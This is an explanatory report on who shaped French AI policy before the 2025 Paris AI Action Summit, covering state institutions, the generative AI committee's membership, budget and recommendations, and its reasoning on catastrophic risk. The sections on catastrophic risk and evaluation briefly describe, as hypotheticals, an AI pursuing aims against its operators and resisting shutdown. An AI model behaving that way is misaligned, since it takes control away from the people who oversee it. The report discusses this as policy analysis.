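# Who shaped French AI policy before the 2025 AI Action Summit

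## Who decides on AI in the French state, and what was at stake before the summit?

France has had a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron received a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani and announced the national AI strategy, a programme of state spending. On 10 and 11 February 2025, Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international summits that began in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The British government had called the first summit mainly because it feared that the most capable AI systems could cause a disaster. In Paris, that risk was one of several subjects, alongside jobs, culture, the environment, investment and global AI governance.

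### The division of powers

The President and the Prime Minister share executive power in France. Voters elect the President for five years, and the President appoints the Prime Minister, chairs the council of ministers and leads on foreign affairs. The Prime Minister directs the government's daily work, but the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, can bring the government down with a vote of no confidence. Macron's camp lost its absolute majority there in 2022, which left every Prime Minister he appointed afterwards vulnerable to such a vote.

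The push on AI has come from the President. Macron announced France's AI strategy in 2018 and then, in October 2021, France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that paid for the strategy's second phase. According to the AI Action Summit's press kit, France offered to host the meeting "at the initiative of its President". He worked through a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, who had just co-chaired the committee that advised the government on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Macron's advisers at the Élysée Palace have no legal powers of their own and publish very little, so their influence is hard to trace, though their careers give some hint of it. Cédric O advised both Macron and the then Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, on the digital economy from 2017, and became the minister in charge of it in March 2019.

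The Prime Minister has power over funding and coordination. Any investment above €15 million under the national AI strategy needs the Prime Minister's agreement, which takes several months to get, according to the Cour des comptes, the state's auditor (*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). Prime Ministers can also create advisory bodies, as Élisabeth Borne did with the committee in September 2023. They also have authority over the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates ministries' work on threats to the country and includes ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency that protects the state and vital companies against computer attacks. The SGDSN gained a direct role in AI only ten days before the summit, when the government announced INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI models. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, names the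 SGDSN and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate as INESIA's joint leaders.

That directorate, the DGE, does most of the daily work on AI. In a job notice, *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), DGE officials describe their task as serving the competitiveness of companies. They run industrial policy and also define the measures by which France regulates the digital sector, so the same people help French AI firms grow and work out how France should regulate them. They mean to keep that position, and in a September 2025 draft scheme for applying the European Union's AI Act, the DGE and the consumer protection and competition directorate (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025) assigned the DGE "strategic coordination" and France's seat on the European board that oversees the Act. The draft would have the CNIL, the data protection authority, enforce several of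 the Act's bans, including the one on software that infers employees' emotions at work.

An economic ministry can take an interest in AI disasters if somebody gives it a reason to, so this arrangement doesn't fully explain why French policy favours industry. The British department that ran the Bletchley Park summit also had the job of promoting technology companies, and it still set up the world's first AI safety institute.

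The national AI coordinator works inside the DGE. The first coordinator worked in one of the Prime Minister's services from February 2018 to November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the economy ministry because the industrial side of the strategy had become more important. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the coordinator as reporting to the Prime Minister, which fits only the first holder of the post. The French government (2023) placed Guillaume Avrin under the head of the DGE when it appointed him in January 2023, and the auditors found the post still there in 2025. Avrin was an engineer who had run AI evaluation at LNE. The DGE describes his job as investing the strategy's funds, keeping ministries consistent with one another, bringing companies and researchers together, and representing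 France in bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

He had very little to do it with. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies with a hand in the strategy's first phase, some of them with functions that nobody had clearly defined, while the coordinator's own team came down to roughly one deputy. The auditors recommended abolishing the post in favour of a general secretariat for AI directly under the Prime Minister, with authority over the other bodies. Events since then suggest that ministers did not think the coordinator indispensable. In a parliamentary question of July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, put the vacancy after the coordinator's departure at eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026. (He credits this to the auditors, whose report came out in November 2025, so the end date at least must come from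 elsewhere.)

The junior minister for digital affairs, whose title has included AI since September 2024, speaks for the government on AI, defends its bills in parliament and monitors how European digital law is applied. The ambassador for digital affairs, at the foreign ministry, represents France in international talks on technology. Henri Verdier had held that post since 2018 and was known as a supporter of open source, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 overview by a writer who moved in French AI safety circles and was then working with the government. Verdier became the summit's envoy for global governance.

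### Four terms

A general-purpose AI model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term comes from the AI Act; people in earlier debates said "foundation model". For example, Mistral Large, from the Paris company Mistral AI, can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write computer code.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it stopped being one as stronger models appeared. A judgement that "current models" are harmless therefore soon goes out of date.

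The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, this way in September 2023. French officials usually call such models "open source", although that term strictly requires more than the weights. Small companies and laboratories can build on an open-weight model without asking permission, but the developer cannot take the model back or stop a user from removing its safeguards.

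Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Someone could misuse a model, for instance by having it guide them through making a pandemic virus despite having no laboratory training. An AI system could also pursue an aim against its operators' wishes when they could no longer shut it down. French experts and the organisers of the first summit differed most on whether either danger is realistic, and how soon.

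### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government invited states, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier models, especially catastrophic ones. Twenty-eight countries, including France, the United States and China, signed a declaration together with the European Union. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintended, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then led an international report for this purpose. South Korea and the United Kingdom held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agenda widened to innovation and inclusion, but the work on safety became more specific. The leaders of ten countries, including France, and of the European Union declared that their publicly backed safety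 institutes would cooperate. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. None of this was binding, but the companies' frameworks were due in time for the summit in France.

The French hosts therefore took over unfinished work. In their press kit, they credited the Bletchley Park summit with starting a scientific consensus and proposed to move on to technical solutions and common standards. They also promised to review the companies' voluntary commitments. All of this was assigned to the working group on "trusted AI", one of five. The other four dealt with work, public-interest AI, global governance, and innovation and culture.

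### From the strategy to the summit

France prepared for the summit during a period of unusual political disorder. On 9 June 2024, after his party's defeat in the European elections, Macron dissolved the National Assembly. No bloc won a majority in the elections that followed, and France had three Prime Ministers between the dissolution and the summit.

| Date | Event | Prime Minister | Digital post |
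|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2018 | Macron launches the national AI strategy | Édouard Philippe | Mounir Mahjoubi |
| 31 March 2019 | Change of digital minister | Philippe | Cédric O |
| 8 November 2021 | The government launches the strategy's second phase | Jean Castex | Cédric O |
| 4 July 2022 | New digital minister, after some weeks without one | Élisabeth Borne | Jean-Noël Barrot |
| 26 January 2023 | Guillaume Avrin becomes national AI coordinator | Borne | Barrot |
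| September 2023 | Borne sets up the committee | Borne | Barrot |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Borne | Barrot |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Borne | Barrot |
| 9–11 January 2024 | Change of government | Gabriel Attal | No junior minister; Bruno Le Maire, economy minister, keeps the portfolio |
| 8 February 2024 | New digital minister | Attal | Marina Ferrari |
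| 13 March 2024 | The committee hands its report to Macron | Attal | Ferrari |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | Attal | Ferrari |
| 9 June 2024 | Macron dissolves the National Assembly | Attal | Ferrari |
| 30 June and 7 July 2024 | Legislative elections | Attal | Ferrari |
| 16 July 2024 | The government resigns and stays on as caretaker | Attal | Ferrari |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Attal (caretaker) | Ferrari (caretaker) |
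| 21 September 2024 | New government | Michel Barnier | Clara Chappaz, as secretary of state |
| 4 December 2024 | The Assembly votes the government out | Barnier | Chappaz |
| 23 December 2024 | New government | François Bayrou | Chappaz, as minister delegate |
| 31 January 2025 | Chappaz announces INESIA | Bayrou | Chappaz |
| 6 February 2025 | Ministers meet on AI and announce a third phase of the strategy | Bayrou | Chappaz |
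| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Bayrou | Chappaz |

The summit's title changed from safety to action before the worst of the political disorder. *Introduction to French AI Policy* reported the new name, along with the names of the five thematic envoys, before the second round of the elections. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024), which appointed a budget adviser, still referred to a summit on the "sécurité" of AI, a French word that covers both safety and security, but this looks like administrative lag. The turn away from a summit purely about safety happened before Barnier or Bayrou took office, so neither man's government can have been responsible for it.

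The junior post that Chappaz held was unsettled. By her own declaration of interests, she had run the French Tech Mission, the state's support service for start-ups, since November 2021. Barnier's government placed her under the minister for higher education and research, according to the state's official gazette, the Journal officiel (2024). In *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, a parliamentary question of October 2024, Philippe Latombe objected that she stood last in the government's order of protocol and that the arrangement reduced her room for action. He added that experts had also disliked the earlier attachment to the economy ministry, because digital policy is about more than the economy. A decree of 23 December nevertheless moved Chappaz back to that ministry (Journal officiel, 2024). The government replied to Latombe in March 2025,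 after the summit, and defended the move as a way of keeping digital policy consistent with economic and technological aims.

Macron, Avrin and Verdier, by contrast, were in their posts before the Bletchley Park summit and still held them in February 2025. Bouverot's team worked on the Paris summit for almost a year. The summit's working groups began meeting in the summer of 2024, when France had only a caretaker government. Barrot became involved again as foreign minister from September 2024, and his ministry coordinated the other ministries' contributions. Because Prime Ministers and junior ministers changed so often, the presidency, its envoys and the permanent officials probably had more say than the formal division of powers suggests.

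The Chinese company DeepSeek also gave France a new reason to think about speed in late January 2025, when it drew worldwide attention with a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of their training cost. In his opening to *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the French government's press kit for the ministers' meeting of 6 February, Bayrou called DeepSeek a meteorite that had restarted the AI race and said France and Europe could not let themselves fall behind.

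That is far from the concerns of the Bletchley Park declaration, which France had signed fifteen months earlier. Companies that stood to gain from light regulation had a motive to push for such a change, and scientists who thought the danger was imaginary had the standing to bring it about. *Introduction to French AI Policy* suggests a simpler explanation, that hardly anyone may have made the case for safety to the French government. These explanations can all be partly true, but they point to different people. Who changed French policy, how did they do it, and how did that affect the attention France paid to catastrophic risk?

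## Who sat on the generative AI committee, and what did it recommend?

At the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France on 28 August 2023, Élisabeth Borne promised business leaders an AI committee, which she launched on 19 September. Two of its members, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, later helped run the Paris summit. The committee's report, which Macron received in March 2024, describes in detail what the government's advisers wanted from AI in the year before the summit.

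### The mandate

The committee had six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), the press release Borne's office issued for the launch, called for more training, investment to help French innovation compete abroad, and rules suited to each sector to guard against abuses. It mentioned ethics, but most of the questions it raised were economic, covering productivity, work, company organisation, and the country's industrial and digital sovereignty. It did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control, although the British government would open the Bletchley Park summit on those subjects six weeks later.

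The members could have taken up such subjects anyway. In the official English version of their report, *AI* (2024), published under the name French Artificial Intelligence Commission, they wrote that they had freely chosen their programme of work and reached their conclusions independently of government and parliament. But before the hearings began, the economist Philippe Aghion, one of the co-chairs, had announced a main line of inquiry. He said in the launch press release that the committee would study how to make up the shortfall against American and Chinese investment. Six months later, that shortfall was the report's central argument for spending more.

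### The fifteen members

Aghion, a specialist in innovation, was a professor at the Collège de France, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research-data centre CASD. His co-chair, Bouverot, chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS), one of the country's most selective colleges. She also chaired Séries Mania, a television festival, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2023). She trained as an engineer and had worked as both a researcher and a company executive, so any single label describes her only roughly, as it does several of the other members.

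| Main place of work in September 2023 | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | Joëlle Barral (scientific director at Google), Nozha Boujemaa (digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon), Bernard Charlès (chief executive of the software company Dassault Systèmes), Luc Julia (chief scientist at the carmaker Renault), Yann LeCun (chief AI scientist at Meta), Arthur Mensch (founder of Mistral) |
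| Universities and public research | Philippe Aghion, Anne Bouverot, Alexandra Bensamoun (law professor), Isabelle Ryl (director of PRAIRIE, a Paris AI institute), Gaël Varoquaux (computer scientist) |
| Government advisory body | Gilles Babinet (president of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises on digital policy) |
| Trade union | Franca Salis-Madinier (national secretary of the CFDT's union for managers) |
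| Philanthropy | Martin Tisné (co-founder of the Open Government Partnership) |
| Consulting | Cédric O (former digital minister) |

Five of the fifteen members had ties to firms that build or sell AI. Barral, LeCun and Mensch worked for developers of large generative models. Charlès ran a company that sells design and simulation software to industry, which counts as selling AI if we include AI features in larger products. *Introduction to French AI Policy* notes that Cédric O had invested in Mistral. The five exclude Boujemaa and Julia, who came from companies that mostly use AI in other businesses.

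The five held a third of the seats, a large share but not a majority, and they did not all stand to gain from the same policies. The committee complained at length about the dominance of a small group of American companies that includes Google and Meta, and Mistral had good reason to want that dominance broken. Some of the recommendations were also unwelcome to anyone who trains models. The committee wanted developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works and tell rights holders whom to contact about it, and it wanted clear labels on AI-generated content. Model developers seem unlikely to have written those passages alone. Bensamoun, who advised the culture ministry on copyright, seems a more likely source, though nobody has published the committee's internal drafts.

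None of the fifteen members was known for work on catastrophic risk or had a public record of arguing that it was serious. Their posts at the time of the launch were in economics, law, computer science, corporate management, digital policy and labour relations. At least two members, LeCun and Mensch, were well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk. Bouverot worried mainly about bias, discrimination and the concentration of power.

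### How the committee worked

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the fifteen members. They all met on Fridays at the Collège de France, for 23 plenary sessions. About 7,000 people contributed through Agora, the government's consultation app, and the committee received about 200 other, unsolicited contacts. It also reported holding 600 hearings. In OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record of a hearing before parliament's office for scientific and technological choices, Bouverot instead said that the committee had heard more than 600 people. Her version is more plausible, since the committee had existed for only six months.

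Those numbers show that the committee listened widely. They don't show whom it listened to most, or whether anyone changed its mind.

The government appointed the members in a personal capacity, for their expertise, so LeCun did not formally speak for Meta, nor Salis-Madinier for the CFDT. Their employers therefore did not have to stand behind the report, but the arrangement did little about conflicts of interest, since Mensch was still running a company while he served on the committee.

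The committee wrote that its members had given the report their "general approval" and that the recommendations represented a "majority consensus". The word "majority" implies that some members disagreed, but the members did not say who or about what when they described their method. Readers therefore can't safely attribute a particular recommendation to a particular member, or assume that all fifteen supported it.

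### Investment and the €10 billion fund

The committee made 25 recommendations and based most of the spending in them on its conclusion that France was falling behind. Venture capital firms invested $2.8 billion in French AI companies in 2022 and $56.8 billion in American ones, twenty times as much. After adjusting for the size of the two economies, the committee estimated that American investment was three or four times as high as French investment, and it recommended that France at least triple its own.

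The committee also estimated that AI could double France's annual growth for a time, leaving the economy between €250 billion and €420 billion larger after ten years. Aghion told OPECST that this estimate was based on a comparison with electricity and information technology, which suggested about one extra percentage point of growth a year for a decade. On jobs, he cited the committee's study of a large sample of French companies, which found that firms that adopted AI then created more jobs than they cut, although those that used it for administration or marketing did cut jobs in those departments. The study had three or four years of hindsight, so it mostly concerned AI from before ChatGPT. Companies that adopt new technology early may also be ones that would have grown anyway.

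The committee's best-known proposal was a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, to be running by the end of 2024, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from companies. The fund would invest in other funds and directly in start-ups, and lend to businesses that wanted to modernise with AI. Aghion explained that France lacks the large pension funds that finance American start-ups, so the private share would have to come mainly from big companies. The committee expected about €25 million from each of the 250 largest French-controlled firms if they all took part, but did not explain why they all would.

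For the longer term, the committee proposed drawing on household savings, which stood at about €6 trillion. It calculated that moving between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of that into innovation would be enough, and said the government could encourage this by changing the tax treatment of life insurance.

### Computing power

Training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and most of the privately owned ones are in the United States. The committee wanted France to become a major site for these chips by 2026, and it explained how it had calculated a target.

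The committee assumed that France should be able to serve five companies training general-purpose models from scratch, 50 adapting such models to particular fields, and 1,000 only using them. It allowed 2,000 chips for each of the five (half for training, half for running the finished model), 200 for each of the 50, and 10 for each of the 1,000. That is 10,000 chips per group and 30,000 in total, all of them H100s, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time. The committee noted that this was 3 per cent of Nvidia's forecast production for 2024, the same as France's share of the world economy.

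The match is suspiciously neat, and the estimate depends on a guess that the next generation of models would need only ten times the computing power of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The committee called its figures short-term projections. They were also modest, since by its own account Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 such chips in 2024 and already had another 300,000.

To reach the target, the committee proposed a group purchase of computing power for French firms, help with electricity connections, and a public guarantee that new data centres would be used. It also wanted a tax credit for companies that rent computing power for research from data centres in France. Foreign suppliers could take part, but the committee argued that importing 80 per cent of the country's computing would be as dangerous as importing 80 per cent of its electricity.

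### Data and the CNIL

The proposals on data caused more argument in parliament. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally lets an organisation process personal data without prior authorisation, as long as it follows the rules and can show that it does. France had kept older procedures in some fields, above all medical research, where a project that departs even slightly from a standard method may need up to three layers of authorisation.

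The committee wanted to abolish prior authorisation for access to health data. It also wanted to add innovation to the CNIL's mandate, broaden the expertise on its board, give it more resources and shorten its response times. Bouverot assured OPECST that the CNIL would keep its protective role. Senator Sonia de La Provôté replied that the report seemed to treat protection as a brake, and argued that protection would be much less of one if lawmakers settled the ethical and legal questions in advance.

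A slow procedure can keep a useful treatment from patients, but checks after the fact come too late for someone whose medical records have already leaked. Requiring a regulator to promote innovation also gives it a new conflict, much like the DGE's.

The committee preferred that AI developers negotiate for cultural data. It proposed a platform where they could agree on access and payment with the holders of French archives and copyrighted works. The archive of the Institut national de l'audiovisuel holds nearly 48 petabytes of broadcasts, a hundred times the size of Common Crawl, a widely used copy of part of the web. The committee hoped such material would make models better at French, but acknowledged that the law did not allow open use of works that publishers and broadcasters must deposit with the state.

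### Researchers, open models and training

The "AI exception" concerned paperwork in public laboratories, not an exemption from regulation. Researchers told the committee that hiring, contracts and grant applications took up at least a third of their time, and that companies commonly paid ten times a public salary. The committee proposed an experiment under the slogan "zero hindrance for researchers". Administrators would commit to response times, researchers could more easily work part-time for companies, and salaries above €80,000 a year would be easier to get. Public funding for AI research would at least double.

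The committee recommended that France support the use and development of open-weight models internationally, along with the means for outsiders to inspect and evaluate them. Aghion told OPECST that third parties can test an open model and help to secure it, that users can adapt it to their own language, that energy use falls when fewer companies have to train a model from scratch, and that new firms can enter the market more easily. These are good arguments for the benefits of openness, especially the one about competition, but the committee's case that openness adds little danger depends on its more general reasoning about risk. Meta and Mistral, both represented on the committee, had built much of their reputation in AI on open-weight models.

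To prevent dominant positions, the committee also asked the European Union to extend the Digital Markets Act, its law on large online platforms, to cover the particular features of AI, and warned that investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic could amount to a form of control.

Training was the first of seven priorities that Bouverot presented to OPECST. The committee wanted AI in every higher-education course, more retraining for workers, and public debates in "AI cafés". Bouverot thought awareness should begin in nursery school, so that children learn to be critical of generated images.

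### What the budget shows

The committee estimated the cost of each recommendation. The estimates add up to €27.4 billion over five years, which the committee rounded to €27 billion in its table and to €5 billion a year elsewhere.

| Recommendation | € million over five years | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| European semiconductors for AI | 7,700 | 28.1% |
| Digital technology and AI in public services | 5,500 | 20.1% |
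| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 | 13.1% |
| Health care | 3,000 | 10.9% |
| Use of AI across the economy | 2,600 | 9.5% |
| AI in higher and secondary education | 1,200 | 4.4% |
| The "AI exception" in public research | 1,025 | 3.7% |
| Computing power | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| AI tools for schools | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Global governance | 300 | 1.1% |
| Continuing vocational training | 200 | 0.7% |
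| AI and the environment | 100 | 0.4% |
| Evaluation of AI systems | 15 | 0.05% |
| The other twelve recommendations | 161 | 0.6% |

These public costs exclude the €7 billion that companies would pay into the fund. Semiconductors and public services together account for almost half of them. The plan was primarily a programme to build up French and European industry and modernise the state.

The €15 million for evaluation is a poor measure of how much the committee cared about it. A chip industry needs factories, whereas evaluation needs engineers, test data and some computing time. Even a government that worried about AI disasters above all else would spend far more on chips if it wanted both. Four of the recommendations, including support for open models and monitoring of market concentration, cost nothing, but that doesn't mean the committee didn't care about them.

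A fairer comparison for evaluation is other work that consists mostly of people and software. The committee set aside €60 million for AI in culture and the media, €35 million for the platform linking developers with cultural archives, and €20 million for training creative professions. Evaluation got €15 million. Over five years, that is €3 million a year, enough for about thirty engineers if each costs €100,000, with nothing left for computing.

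The committee intended some of that money for standards and independent auditors who could establish whether a medical system is reliable or a recruitment tool discriminates, rather than for the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park. It also considered adversarial testing a promising method. In such testing, a team tries to make a model misbehave, and it could also look for dangerous capabilities. The budget therefore suggests that the committee saw evaluation as a modest support for the market, but its view of catastrophic risk has to be judged from what it wrote on that subject.

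France had committed about €3 billion of public money to AI over eight years, Aghion said, and the committee now wanted €5 billion a year, about thirteen times the previous rate. He called this realistic because it was only 0.3 per cent of public spending and because growth would later help repay the debt. Senator David Ros pointed out that the government had just announced cuts to research and higher education.

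### What the government had adopted by February 2025

Nobody had arranged to follow up the recommendations. When the deputy Pierre Henriet asked at the OPECST hearing who would oversee them, Bouverot put the question back to parliament and asked whether the committee might report on progress every six months. Aghion called for national unity on AI across changes of government, less than three months before Macron dissolved the National Assembly.

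The committee had wanted a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. The strategy's third phase came only in February 2025, and the Cour des comptes (2025) found that its outline became clear over the following months. So when the summit opened, the state had no settled programme on the scale the committee had proposed. In the press kit for the ministers' meeting of 6 February, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), the government counted just over €2.5 billion invested in AI research and technology since 2018, about half of what the committee wanted in a single year.

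Some of the larger proposals needed votes that governments struggled to win. The €10 billion fund required €3 billion of public money, and Barnier's government fell in December 2024 during a fight over the budget. Reforming access to health data meant changing rules that French legislators had chosen to keep when the GDPR made them optional.

Evaluation cost little and needed no such vote, and the government moved quickly on it. In May 2024, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, it announced an AI evaluation centre to be run by LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science. INESIA followed in January 2025. Both fit the committee's call for public evaluation capacity, but the committee had advised against a French "AI Safety Office" that would enforce the whole AI Act alone. In their draft enforcement scheme of September 2025, officials followed that advice and divided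 the work among several authorities.

France also had an early opportunity to act on the recommendation for a diplomatic initiative on AI, because it had already agreed to host the next summit. In March 2024, the month Bouverot and Aghion delivered their report, Macron put her in charge of organising the summit, according to a handbook by AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association.

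## How did the committee reason about catastrophic risk?

The committee discussed danger mainly in a chapter titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Under the question "Should we be afraid of AI?", it answered no, but said people should be vigilant, as with any tool. This discussion fills three of the report's more than 120 pages. At the end of the same chapter, the committee asked whether France should prepare for an AI smarter than humans and answered yes, which doesn't fit well with its first answer.

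### Trains and electricity

The committee began with a declaration that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. But the committee's footnote cites a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the declaration but not the letter. A member who had followed this debate would probably have caught the mistake, though most long reports contain some footnote errors.

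The committee also cited a survey in which 68 per cent of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development, as did 79 per cent of Chinese and 74 per cent of American respondents. It took the figures as a sign of how people perceive AI, then turned to history without discussing whether a pause would be a good idea.

The committee argued that new technologies have always frightened people, sometimes with reason. Early rail passengers wrongly feared that the speed of the train would blind them, but railways did have serious accidents, and public authorities had to respond to them. The committee concluded that the state should respond to the risks of AI in proportion, without depriving people of the benefits. It added that there would be many AI tools rather than "one AI", and that a tool for health care needs different precautions from a tool for advertising.

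This reasoning makes sense for accidents like train crashes, which kill people on one train and let engineers find out what went wrong and make later trains safer. It doesn't work well for an engineered pandemic, where the first accident might be the catastrophe. The point about many tools is also incomplete, because hundreds of them may run on the same general-purpose AI model and share whatever dangerous abilities it has.

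### Three classes of risk

The committee sorted the risks of generative AI into three classes. It used "systemic" to mean risks to society as a whole, a broader meaning than the term has in the AI Act.

| Class | Examples from the committee's diagram | Response the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfection | Discrimination, leaks of confidential information, accidents | Careful evaluation and supervision in sensitive fields such as health care and policing |
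| Malicious use | Cybercrime, biosecurity, mass surveillance, disinformation | Use of the same technology by defenders |
| Systemic risk | Concentration of power, disruption of the labour market, "critical emergent behavior" | Industrial and competition policy, capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, governance |

The diagram's closest reference to loss of control is "critical emergent behavior," a phrase the committee did not explain in the text beside it. There, the committee discussed jobs and market concentration, then wrote a few sentences about existential threats.

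### The RAND study

The committee claimed that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. It cited one source, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute.

The RAND researchers asked small teams to play terrorists planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams, one with only internet access and two that could also use a large language model. The twelve teams had up to seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Experts then scored how workable the plans were. Plans from teams with a model scored about the same as plans from teams without one, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

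Only four teams worked without a model, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They tested planning on paper, which is weak evidence of whether a model can help somebody whose cell cultures keep dying. They did not test chemical weapons at all, so the committee's footnote supports only a third of its sentence. The models dated from 2023, and the committee left out a warning from Mouton, Lucas and Guest that they did not know whether attack planning lay just beyond what those models could do, in which case the next ones might manage it.

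Still, the claim about biological weapons was a fair reading of the evidence in March 2024. OpenAI had published a larger experiment that January, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers were more accurate by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but researchers at RAND, which did not sell language models, found much the same thing.

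The committee cited the RAND study again when it argued that open-weight models pose no significant extra risk compared with closed ones. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 per cent and make non-consensual images easier to create. But it reasoned that restricting new models would not reduce the risk, because models with these abilities were already widely available online.

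That reasoning works for abilities that existing open models already have. But a future model might be the first that can guide an amateur through making a virus, and withholding its weights would then greatly reduce the risk. The committee based its recommendation of lasting support for open models on a test of 2023 models, and it did not say what results should make France reconsider.

### Cyberattacks

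The committee cited no source for its claim about cyberattacks. It wrote that criminals had begun using generative AI to make convincing forgeries, just as robbers a century earlier had begun escaping by car. It saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided that defenders could adopt the technology too.

The proviso makes this claim much weaker, because if the attackers win, the committee can say that the defenders were too slow. "Permanently" also allows for several very bad years. The committee did follow up on the proviso by recommending the development of tools to detect attacks that use or target AI, but it set no separate budget for them.

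### "Call for vigilance"

The committee wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. It called such prospects hypothetical, said they might never come about, and refused to make them "the alpha and omega" of its approach. But it said these prospects "call for vigilance", and that France therefore needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems and the governance to respond to new risks.

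The committee's use of "let alone" wrongly implied that an AI would have to outperform people at everything before it could endanger them all. A system that excelled at virology but was poor at other tasks could help someone start a pandemic. The committee's conclusion is still better than its argument, because a state that tests the most advanced models has some chance of noticing when reassuring findings go out of date.

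That conclusion was largely absent from the committee's recommendation on evaluation, more than 80 pages later. There the committee worried about systems that invent facts, discriminate, reveal confidential data, generate child sexual abuse material or threaten their users. It did not ask for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or resist being shut down.

The committee was more ambitious about international governance. It proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the IPCC does for climate change. It could have done more about catastrophic risk than the voluntary promises made at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, if states had given it that job. But the committee had other priorities for it, such as auditing and projects in the general interest. The committee noted with some satisfaction that France had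 also stressed the benefits of AI at Bletchley Park, where existential risk dominated the discussion.

### Machines that surpass humans

In the chapter's last section, the committee predicted that machines would overtake humans in more and more areas. It expected models to get facts right, reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. It thought AI would probably support people in every task, at work and at home, by the end of the decade. It expected robots to take longer because machines often struggle with tasks people find easy.

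Much of this forecast has held up. Six months after the committee reported, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

The committee also predicted that the overtaking would "in all likelihood" be gradual, but it gave no real argument for this and did not say how slow "gradual" was. A change spread over five years is gradual compared with one that happens overnight, yet it leaves little time to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. A slow approach also doesn't make the result safe. If nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its operators, it doesn't help much that its predecessors were only slightly less capable.

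The committee imagined a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place, and a few companies take most of the value the economy produces. At least some humans remain in charge throughout. As a remedy, the committee offered "continuous anticipation and preparation" and its own plan, which it described as the first few miles of the road. It did not use the forecast to propose safety measures, and named no capability that should trigger extra tests and no condition for delaying a model's release. LeCun and Mensch, the committee's two known sceptics of catastrophic risk, would presumably have been comfortable with that, but nothing published shows who wrote the passage.

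### The critics

Lucie Philippon's *Introduction to French AI Policy* accuses the committee of treating current capabilities as a fixed point and not thinking about future ones. It also calls the committee "overly dismissive" of AI risks and objects to its comparison of fear of AI to the overblown fears that greeted electricity and trains.

The committee wrote a whole section about future capabilities, so Philippon is wrong that it did not think about them. Her description of the historical comparison also leaves out the committee's point that some of the old fears were justified. And the committee took several risks seriously, especially discrimination and the concentration of power. But Philippon is right about the arguments that mattered most for policy. On weapons and open models, the committee reasoned from what existing models could do, then recommended policies that would apply to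 their successors. This is harder to excuse because the committee expected models to improve quickly, so it had reason to doubt that a finding from 2023 would last.

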